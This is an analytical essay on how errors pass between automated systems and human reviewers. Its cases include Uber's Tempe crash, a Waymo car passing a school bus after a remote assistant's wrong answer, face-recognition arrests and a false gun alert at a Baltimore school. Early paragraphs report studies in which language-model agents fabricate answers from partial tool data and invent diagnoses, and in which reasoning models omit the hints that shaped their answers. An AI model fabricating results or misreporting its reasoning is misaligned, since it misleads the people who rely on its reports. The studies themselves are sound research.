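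Models that generate a chain of reasoning before answering noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than models from the same families that don't, but changed their next step 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about the same share of tasks. Another language model judged whether each fault had been noticed, and it agreed with a human on 85.9% of a sample, so small differences may not be reliable.

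An instruction to check each result did not affect error detection in Kraishan's experiment, although prompts helped in both medical studies. The type of error may explain the difference. A model can compare an invented medical detail with what it has learned about medicine, but a wrong account balance may look reasonable until another source contradicts it.

*SSCBench* (2026), a study of how to interpret fault-injection tests, notes that a later tool call may reveal the truth before the model acts on the error, only afterwards, or never. Two runs can therefore contain the same planted error and end with the same wrong answer, even though the model could have caught it in only one. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), for example, researchers altered a model's request after the model had written it, replacing London with Manchester or one patient's identifier with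 another's. The model could detect the change only from the answer that came back. An answer headed "Manchester" would reveal the change, but a patient record with no name might not.

Missing an error doesn't always ruin the task. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and wrong values did not lower that figure by more than chance variation. Each fault occurred only once and left the underlying data intact, so a later call could return the correct value, whereas a biased sensor would repeat the error.

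In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found that incomplete data caused more problems than outright refusals. When a tool refused access, the models tended to report the failure. When it returned only part of the data, they made up an answer in up to 38% of cases, typically after accepting the partial data without retrying or mentioning a problem. A missing input can have the same effect. In *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, Sapio (2026) reports that when researchers left out the medical image, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented diagnoses in 18% of cases, based on assumptions about the patient's demographic group.

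A diagnosis of this kind is harder to catch than Uber's switching labels. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a conventional model may give a wrong category or probability, while a language model can place the error inside a fluent and convincing explanation. The explanation may also include correct facts about the patient, which make the error look better supported.

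### One network or several stages

Most of the delay in Tempe arose at the handoff between labelling and forecasting. A modular system such as Uber's has this handoff because separate components handle detection, forecasting and planning, and pass results to one another. An end-to-end driving system removes it by using one neural network to turn sensor data into a path or steering and braking commands. Developers train the whole network together on examples of driving.

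The main argument for end-to-end training is that a label discards most of what the sensors recorded. A single network can slow the car without first classifying an object as a vehicle or a bicycle, and it can respond directly to the object's sideways movement. Training also adjusts every part of the network to improve driving, while a separately trained detector may get better at naming objects without improving the driving.

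The Tempe crash supports this argument only in part. The handoff between modules discarded the information that mattered most, but Uber fixed the handoff without abandoning its modules. Modules can also pass on several possible labels, with a probability for each. An end-to-end network can have gaps too, for instance if its training examples include few people pushing bicycles across dark roads. Engineers could have found Uber's rule about crosswalks by reading the code, but a gap in millions of driving examples is much harder to find before a crash.

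Modular systems also make it easier to see where an error began. The timeline exists because Uber's software stored a label and a forecast for each moment. It shows early detection followed by several seconds of bad forecasts, so Uber knew which rules to change. A comparable log from an end-to-end system might contain only the sensor data and a late braking command. Engineers could still replay the crash through a new version, as Uber did, and see whether the car would brake in time, but that wouldn't tell them which part of the old version had failed. They would also need a handoff between stages to swap in correct upstream results, as the neuroscience researchers did with Codex and Claude Code.

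Developers can try to get both advantages by training the network as a whole while also having it output the objects it has detected and their likely paths. Those outputs help engineers trace errors only if the driving commands depend on them. Research on language models gives some reason for doubt. Kraishan cites a finding that reasoning models only sometimes mentioned the hints that had influenced their answers. A driving network might similarly output "pedestrian" while computing the vehicle's path from something else. Engineers can test this by changing the detection inside the network and checking whether the vehicle's path changes too.

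Determining which design crashes less often would require crash rates from comparable roads and conditions. The difference in traceability matters most after a rare crash. A company with a large fleet can collect more examples of a common mistake and retrain its network without knowing exactly where the error began, but an investigator with a single crash to explain depends much more on a record of what happened between the sensor and the brakes.

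## How human reviewers misread or wrongly confirm what the system reports

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students, then drove past it after a human reviewer in Michigan gave the car a wrong answer. Organisations add human review to catch a machine's errors, but in this case the reviewer introduced an error after the car had acted correctly.

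### The school bus in Austin

The facts come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), whose findings are preliminary and may change. The bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The unoccupied Waymo, travelling the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

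Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind the Waymo also passed the bus. Six vehicles passed in all, and nobody crashed.

Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's query. The NTSB gives the same order of events but does not say that one caused the other. If Shepardson is right, the Waymo's software used the other drivers' violations as evidence against a correct reading.

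Waymo described the assistants' job in a letter of 17 February 2026, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. They don't watch the cars continuously. When a car sends a request, an available assistant answers it, on average within "a matter of seconds", and is then free to take another. The car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an answer arrives. The assistants' answers therefore matter mostly in the cases the software could not settle quickly, which are probably harder than average for people too.

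The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Its page doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No" or describe the pictures on the assistant's screen.

### What the yes-or-no question did

The NTSB has made no finding about the wording of the prompt. On analysis, though, the format looks like a weak point.

The prompt combined the questions of whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. An assistant could answer "No" after mistaking the bus for another vehicle or after overlooking the lights, and the log entry would be the same either way. The prompt also left out the decision that depended on the answer, which was whether the car could legally move. An assistant who had been asked that directly might have looked for the stop arms or for children at the kerb.

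A wrong "No" is also far more dangerous than a wrong "Yes". It sends the car past a bus while children may be crossing the road, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait needlessly until the situation becomes clear. A yes-or-no prompt treats both answers alike unless the designers require stronger evidence for "No".

The answer also replaced the car's own caution. The car had stopped, so its software had some evidence of a school bus with active signals, and a "No" from a fallible person should have weakened that evidence without erasing it. Suppose that the software put the chance of active signals at 90%, and that assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time, whatever the true answer. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is:

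(0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. The example still shows how much a car can lose by treating the reviewer's answer as final. Even when the reviewer is right 98% of the time, a 16% chance that children are boarding a bus is a good reason for the car to stay stopped.

Waymo writes in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff "provide advice which the system can decide to use or reject". Its letter to Senator Edward J. Markey gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office on seven self-driving companies, concludes that the Austin case casts doubt on such assurances.

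In Waymo's example, the car can reject a path because its sensors detect a cyclist there. Rejecting an answer is harder in the Austin case, where the car sent the question because its own evidence was inconclusive. The designers would have to program the software to keep that evidence and compare it with the answer.

Markey also asks in the report whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay from its US centres at about 150 milliseconds. A delay that short can't easily explain the assistant's answer, since the Waymo vehicle had already stood there while several cars went by, and the stop arms were still out when it left. The licence question mainly concerns Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, who make up about half the total.

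Nobody outside the companies can work out how often such answers are wrong. All seven refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo says it logs and regularly audits every interaction, so it should be able to count the wrong answers itself.

### The recall and the incidents after it

A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software because a different defect made its cars pass school buses. The company described that defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo had programmed its cars not to block priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, a software update changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they might be blocking it and drove on to clear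 the road.

The rule about blocking buses had existed before without causing this behaviour. It was a dormant fault that the new predictions activated. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the defect and no collisions.

The filing doesn't mention remote assistance. The fix could therefore work as described and still allow the same violation if the car stops and a person then wrongly tells it that there is no active school bus. NHTSA had asked about this possibility before it happened. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, the agency told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

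The violations continued after the update, though the early counts are hard to interpret. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA email of 24 November, cites 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. The district said five occurred in November after Waymo had reported software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some of those cars may not have received the fix yet, because the rollout took until 17 November. The delay can't explain the incidents of January 2026, by which time the district's total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

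On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the review covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo finished the update. Most of the incidents in the Austin district's January total occurred before then, so NHTSA must also be counting others. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

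Waymo also argues that its cars do better around school buses than people do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer points to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher, disagrees in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimating that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The raw totals aren't comparable because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped school buses it encountered.

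### Accepting a wrong machine output

In Austin, a machine accepted a person's mistake. Psychologists have done much more research on the reverse, automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. It can lead someone to act on a false report or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't raise an alert.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, even though their instruments showed it. Students without the aid missed about 3% of the same events.

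Experts make these mistakes too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans on a standard scale of suspicion. Each scan came with a rating attributed to an AI system, and the researchers had made 12 of these ratings wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
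| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, so a hospital that measured its reviewers on ordinary days could easily conclude that junior staff were just as good as senior staff. Even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But that group had only five people, and a laboratory test in which a quarter of the suggestions are wrong differs from clinical practice.

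Training in AI doesn't remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six patient cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

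A doctor who sees the machine's answer before assessing the case is probably more likely to agree with it. The doctor tends to look for evidence that fits the answer, and agreeing takes less work than starting again. Disagreeing can also be personally risky, because a reviewer may have to justify overruling a correct alert but can blame the machine after confirming a false one.

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes all of this worse. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology experts in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. The experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been right. A time limit didn't make such reversals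 more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

A reviewer who is short of time may have no chance to collect other evidence. The pathologists could see the whole image, but a remote assistant who answers in seconds depends on what the car sends, and looking more closely at a poor picture may not help.

### Distrust after many false alarms

Reviewers can also make the opposite error and dismiss a correct alert because so many earlier ones were false. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. It is partly a reasonable response to the base rate. In the school district example above, only 9 of 1,009 weapon alerts were correct, so a guard who cancelled every alert without looking would be right 99% of the time but would dismiss all 9 correct ones.

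Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and checked whether each monitor alarm had called for any action. In intensive care, 87% of alarms had not, and neither had 99% on an ordinary ward. The more of these non-actionable alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The study was observational, so a busy shift could account for some of the delay.

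Air traffic control is a counterexample. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined alerts warning US controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Close to half of the alerts were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no less likely to respond to the real ones. This may be because controllers can see both aircraft on the same screen, so checking an alert takes little effort and the cause of a false one is usually obvious.

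Automation bias and alarm fatigue can affect the same person on the same day. A guard may dismiss a weapon alert from a camera that often flags umbrellas, then assume an unwatched corridor is safe because the system has raised no alert. A single score for reviewers' trust in the system would not show both problems, so managers need to know how often reviewers confirm false alerts and how often they cancel true ones.

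### From a possible match to an arrest

When police use face recognition, several people review the result in turn, and each can mistake the previous reviewer's opinion for stronger evidence than it was. A search compares a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs such as earlier arrest photos.

| Step | What comes out | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
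| Software search | A ranked list of similar faces | Which people in the database look most like the picture; the culprit may not be in the database |
| Analyst | One "possible match" | A person also thinks that the faces look alike |
| Detective | A suspect's photo in a line-up | Nothing new, unless the detective has found other evidence |
| Witness | A chosen photo | The face resembles what the witness remembers |
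| Warrant or arrest | A suspect "identified by a witness" | Only what the earlier steps showed |

The wording becomes more certain at each step, but nobody has to add evidence independent of the face. The analyst's step is also less reliable than it sounds. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed participants a target face with eight candidates from a search. For adult faces, participants made errors on more than half of the searches. Passport officers who did this work daily were no better than students, although specially trained examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

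A New York case from 2025 followed most of these steps. Maria Cramer and Kashmir Hill reported it in The New York Times that August. In February, a woman told police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her in a Manhattan building. She described him as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and 160 pounds. Police ran a grainy security-camera image through face recognition, which returned several possible matches, including an old arrest photo of Trevis Williams, a Brooklyn man.

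Under the police department's rules, such a match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. A detective put Williams's photo in a line-up, and the woman picked it out. Police arrested him in April and held him for more than two days. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and location data from his phone placed him about 12 miles away at the time. Prosecutors dropped the case in July.

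The line-up depended on the search, though it looked like confirmation from a second source. The software had picked Williams from a large database because he looked like the man in the video, so a witness who had seen that man was likely to find Williams familiar too. The other people in a line-up usually match only a general description. A bigger database makes this worse because it is more likely to contain an innocent person who closely resembles the culprit. Height, weight and phone location would have been better checks because the software had not used them to choose him.

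Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on a warrant in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. A state police analyst had picked his expired driving-licence photo from a list of possible matches, where it ranked ninth. The analyst's report included a warning in capital letters that this was not a positive identification or probable cause for an arrest. A detective then showed a photo line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she chose Williams. Williams alleged in his lawsuit that the detective's warrant request left out facts that would have revealed how weak this identification was.

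In both cities, the match came with a warning that did not prevent the arrest. Each detective could claim to have followed the warning, because the arrest formally rested on the line-up. A judge who reads "the witness identified the suspect" can't tell that most of the evidence is a single resemblance, counted once in the match and again in the line-up, unless the request also explains how the suspect got into the line-up.

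### When review removes errors

Human review can work well on a large scale, as it does with traffic cameras in Queensland, Australia. Roadside cameras photograph drivers, and AI software looks for people holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt properly. Staff at an outside company check the pictures the software flags, and the state revenue office reviews the cases they pass on before a fine can go out.

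The Queensland Audit Office examined this system in *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). In 2024, the software made about 208 million assessments, which led to about 114,000 fines, or roughly one for every 1,800 assessments. A fine therefore depends on far more than the software's first decision. But the software cleared most drivers itself, so these totals don't show how much of the filtering the reviewers did. To measure that, an auditor would compare how many flagged pictures enter and leave each human check, then re-examine a sample of both the confirmed and the rejected cases.

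This work suits human review better than the Austin prompt did. The reviewer looks at a still image and can take another minute without putting anyone in danger. The image contains most of the evidence for the offence, so the reviewer can check the software's finding directly. A wrong cancellation only lets one driver off a fine. Two organisations look at each case before the state acts, and the driver can contest the result.

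Two reviews protect drivers less if both teams make the same mistakes. A dark object in a driver's hand may look like a phone to everyone who sees the picture, and the second reviewer knows that someone has already confirmed it as one. Sending the second team some cases that the first team had rejected, without telling them which, would show how much they rely on the earlier decision.

Reviewers also can't correct the software's misses, because they never see pictures of the drivers it missed. A correct review can also fail to prevent a later error, as at Kenwood, where staff cancelled the false gun alert but police still came.

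## How an alert reaches the wrong person

On the evening of 20 October 2025, three officials reviewed a gun alert from Kenwood High School, decided there was no threat, and cancelled it within two minutes. Seventeen minutes later, police arrived and handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps with friends after football practice. The review had worked, but faults in the routing still sent the false alert to armed officers.

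### The evening at Kenwood

Baltimore County's schools introduced Omnilert's gun-detection software in 2023 and run it on their existing security cameras. When the software flags a possible gun, Omnilert's own monitoring staff check the picture before passing it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police, describes the next steps. Trained staff in the district's safety department either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody should take further action. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

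Most of the times below come from that statement, but the dispatch time comes from a lawsuit Allen and three friends filed in November 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event | What the people acting had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends out the alert | A possible gun |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it | No threat |
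| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer who works with the school), who calls the local precinct | A possible gun |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school | A suspicious person with a weapon |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | A suspicious person with a weapon |
| Later | Police tell the principal that they have cleared the grounds, and the principal notices the cancellation | No threat |

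*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) retells the lawsuit's account of what followed. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards the boys. They handcuffed and searched all four boys and found no weapon, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the alert's cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline and the lawsuit both put it before the principal's call. That order makes the case a failure of routing rather than slow review.

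Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving complaints about the system and reported its findings in November 2025. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the inspector general found that 15 people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the county police.

### What set off the alert

Accounts of what triggered the alert differ. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Banner that the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. Allen, who said police had shown him the image, disagreed: "It looked like a bag of chips." The inspector general concluded that the software had responded not to the bag alone but to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near his hip or pocket. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026),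 the inspector general also cited the object's reflective properties, so the finding partly overlaps with the company's explanation.

The right fix depends on what caused the alert. If it was the bag's surface, Omnilert could train the software on more pictures of shiny packaging. If it was mainly the hand, a phone or a glove held the same way might also set off an alert.

According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. Omnilert's staff reviewed the picture and passed it on, but the three officials recognised the mistake within two minutes despite the score.

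Omnilert's staff remove most of the software's mistakes. Matthews reports that the inspector general found they filtered out 96% of flagged objects, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district over two years required police notification. At these rates, if the software flagged 10,000 objects, the district would receive about 400 alerts, and fewer than 4 would require police notification.

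The students' lawyers describe the last figure as a false-alarm rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that some of those alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were errors. A low share is also to be expected because guns are rare in schools. The important fact for routing is that police had reason to act on almost none of the alerts they received.

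The inspector general found no racial bias in the system because, according to The Banner, the software focuses on moving objects and doesn't consider a person's race or gender. That doesn't rule out unequal error rates. A pulse oximeter doesn't consider race either, yet it misses low oxygen more often in patients with dark skin. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups of students would be a better test. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also questioned whether the principal would have involved the police if the boys had been white, which no test of the software could answer.

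### A recipient who was not meant to decide

The district's procedure gave the principal no part in deciding whether the alert was real. A lawyer for the students asks in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* whether the principal had the authority to override the cancellation. The procedure gave that authority to the safety department, but the principal didn't need it to call the police, and a principal who believes that a student has a gun would be expected to call them.

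This makes "for awareness" an unreliable instruction, because people receive alarming information about children in their care and are expected to do nothing with it. Principals might follow the instruction if the message stated who was reviewing the alert and when to expect a decision, because they could then see that someone was already dealing with it.

According to WMAR-2 News, the lawsuit claims that the principal "overrode" the cancellation, which suggests a deliberate choice. The inspector general describes a principal who hadn't noticed the cancellation. The inspector general also says, in a passage quoted by The Banner, that the principal tried to contact safety staff that evening. If that attempt came before the call to the resource officer, the principal had tried the proper channel and got no answer in time.

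Training might have made the roles clearer. The district told investigators it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it produced no attendance logs, and the inspector general couldn't verify the claim. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica, says this principal had received no Omnilert training.

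### A correction that does not catch up

Omnilert says that when the reviewers cancelled the alert, it notified everyone who had received it. That may well be true, but recipients can still miss a notice that was delivered. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message", which put the people who examined the image most carefully at particular risk of missing the cancellation.

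Sending a correction as a separate message also leaves the original alert unchanged on the phone, so anyone who opens it ten minutes later still sees a possible gun. If the cancellation had replaced the picture or put a banner across it, the principal would have seen the current status while looking at the evidence.

Another limit was that the cancellation went only to the people who had received the alert, while the warning then spread beyond them. Simpson reports that the responding officers hadn't seen the cancellation. According to the lawsuit, the principal had forwarded a screenshot, and a screenshot doesn't update when the alert's status changes. When someone passes on a copy, the system has no record of the new recipient.

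Police have made the same mistake with stolen cars. Automated number plate readers photograph passing vehicles, and software compares the plates with a list of wanted ones. In November 2018, sheriff's deputies in Contra Costa County, California, stopped Brian Hofer and his brother at gunpoint after a reader matched their rental car to a stolen vehicle. Hofer said in a lawsuit that police had already recovered the car but its entry had stayed on the list. The camera had read the plate correctly, but the deputies were acting on a theft report that was no longer true.

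Many plate readers work from a downloaded copy of the list, so even a prompt deletion takes effect only at the next download. Until then, the owner of a recovered car can drive past a reader that still flags it as stolen. An officer can catch the error by checking the original list before making the stop, provided someone has already removed the car from that list.

### A cancelled alert that starts again

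The school resource officer's call to the precinct started a second incident, a police report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Closing the Omnilert alert did not cancel that report. The school's safety staff could have looked at their screens at 7:20 and correctly seen that no alert was active.

The new report may also have seemed more reliable than the old one, though both were based on the same picture. A call from a police officer about a named school sounds like information from someone at the scene, and a dispatcher who took it that way would see no reason to look for a cancelled camera alert.

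The district says that the resource officer called the precinct because the alert had come in after school hours. That call bypassed the safety department, which had reviewed the alert. The inspector general warned, according to WMAR-2 News, that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. After 7:17, a school official who learned of the mistake would have had to reach the officers through the police and couldn't simply have canceled the alert again.

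*Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing the students, proposes connecting the two channels. Dispatch systems would log cancellations automatically, and dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending officers. That would work only if the dispatcher knew that the call had started with an alert, which a dispatcher couldn't tell from the words "suspicious person with a weapon". The group also proposes telling responding officers when a call comes from an AI alert, and both proposals depend on the caller giving that information.

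The group also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This would have stopped the principal's report if the principal had known about the cancellation. But it could also prevent a teacher who sees a real gun from overriding the reviewers' mistake. An exception for anyone who has seen the weapon directly would address this, since that person has evidence the reviewers lacked.

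### How the doubt drops out

The warning lost its uncertainty as people passed it on. UA.News reports that the principal messaged the resource officer that the object "might not" be a weapon. By the time the first officer arrived, the report was of a person with a weapon. The accounts don't establish who dropped the qualification, but police keep radio descriptions short, so someone may have shortened a description of a blurry object flagged by a computer to "a weapon".

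The missing words could have changed how the officers approached. Officers who hear "person with a weapon" prepare for an armed person, but hearing "camera software flagged an object, and the principal isn't sure" would give them a reason to look at the image first. According to WMAR-2 News, the lawsuit claims that the responding officers had the picture of Allen and failed to review it before drawing their guns. If so, the right people had the evidence, but they already had a summary of what it showed.

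The same loss occurred without a school or alert company in a San Francisco case, described in the federal appeals court ruling *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014). One night in March 2009, a plate reader on a police car misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate and matched it to a stolen vehicle. The photograph was too dark and blurred to read. The officers were busy with someone in custody, so they radioed the number in. The dispatcher confirmed that the number belonged to a stolen truck.

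Green was driving a Lexus saloon. A sergeant who had heard the radio traffic stopped her without reading her whole plate, and officers handcuffed her at gunpoint. The dispatcher's confirmation was accurate, but it was for the number the software had produced, not the one on Green's plate. Officers listening over the radio could easily mistake a check of the list for a check of the car. Comparing the car's plate or type with the report would have exposed the error in seconds.

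A relayed message therefore needs to include at least the source of the claim and what nobody has yet checked. In Green's case, the message would have included "plate not confirmed by eye", and at Kenwood, "from a camera alert, status not checked".

### A queue too full to answer

An alert can also reach the right people but go unanswered for too long. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to much of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Many Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

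Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the outage. But the outage also caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion, which could happen even if every answer was correct.

A queue like this can grow suddenly because the cars all need help for the same reason. When requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, the average wait, including the time it takes to answer, is roughly:

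average wait = (number of cars ÷ answers per minute) − driving time between requests

Suppose that 1,000 cars share 70 assistants, about the number Waymo later reported having on duty, and that each answer takes 20 seconds. The assistants can then give 210 answers a minute. If each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, about 50 requests arrive each minute, and an assistant is nearly always free. If a blackout cuts the driving time between requests to two minutes, the wait rises to about 2.8 minutes, and about 580 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment.

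Apart from the number of assistants, these figures are invented, but they show why the average response time in an ordinary week is a poor guide to waits during a blackout. Staff who answer within seconds on a normal day can leave more than half the fleet waiting in a blackout. Doubling the number of assistants would cut the average wait to about 23 seconds if requests arrived evenly, but most of the assistants would be idle on other days.

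The alternative is for the cars to request help less often. If each car in the example did so only once every five minutes, the original 70 assistants could keep up. Waymo chose this approach and said it would give its cars information about power failures so that they could proceed more decisively. This shortens the queue by removing some of the human checks, so its safety depends on how well the cars handle junctions on their own when the traffic lights are out.

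Stopping and waiting is also a safer default for one car than for hundreds. A Waymo in Austin would have protected the children boarding the bus by staying still, but cars that stayed still in San Francisco obstructed streets in a city where emergency vehicles also needed to move. A company will not find that problem if it tests its remote assistance one car at a time.

### The recommendations and the district's response

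The inspector general recommended that the district's safety department review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the alert in the same format. The report also called for training twice a year for the school system's executive staff and the county police.

The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that the report affirmed its account of the incident. It had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November, and reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. In its October statement, it had told administrators to take concerns directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools.

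Retraining addresses the principal's mistake but leaves much of the routing unchanged. A well-trained principal can still miss a text message while enlarging a picture, and trained staff leave. The app and the shorter list of recipients would help more, because people would have to remember the rule less often. The direct line to the executive director helps only if someone answers it outside office hours, such as on a Monday evening.

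### Sending alerts to many people or to few

The main argument for sending alerts widely is speed. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the gunman at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds. A two-minute review, like the one at Kenwood, would have finished long after the shooting. Staff inside the building can lock doors and move students away only if they know about the threat at once.

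Omnilert defends its approach by saying that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". This is a good reason to show a reviewer any object that might be a gun, but a weaker reason to show it to ten police officers before the reviewer has decided. Wide distribution would not have helped at Antioch, where the software missed the gun and so produced no alert. Undark found little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented real shootings. The Baltimore County district says it has examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, which it shared with a county councilman.

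Wide distribution also protects against a single absent reviewer. Suppose that each person with authority to decide has a 20% chance of not seeing an alert within a minute. If three such people receive it, the chance that none of them sees it in that time falls to 0.8%, and with four it falls to 0.16%, if their absences are independent. Adding people who can't decide doesn't lower it further. A phone network failure could still cut off everyone at once, which is a reason to add a second means of contact rather than more people.

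Each additional recipient is also another person who might act on a cancelled alert. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. At that rate, if each alert went to a dozen people with no part in the decision, there would be more than 52,000 chances a year for someone to miss a cancellation and call the police. Even if that happened once in 50,000 times, the county could expect about one mistaken armed response a year.

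Kenwood is also a reason to doubt that extra recipients will correct one another. Ten people in the county police received the notification, and a police sergeant had helped cancel it. The students' lawyer asks why none of them told the officers on their way to the school. They may not have known that anyone was going, since the new report had arrived through the precinct, or each may have assumed that someone else had passed on the correction.

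One compromise is to wait for the vendor to check a detection before alerting anyone. In CBS News' *27J Schools incorporate AI system to detect guns*, the head of IntelliSee, which supplies a Colorado school district, says his team alerts the school and the police as soon as it verifies a detection. Omnilert's staff had also checked the Kenwood picture before forwarding it. Even after the vendor's check, a second review by the school must finish before the police act. Otherwise, the school can only send a cancellation, which may not reach the police in time.

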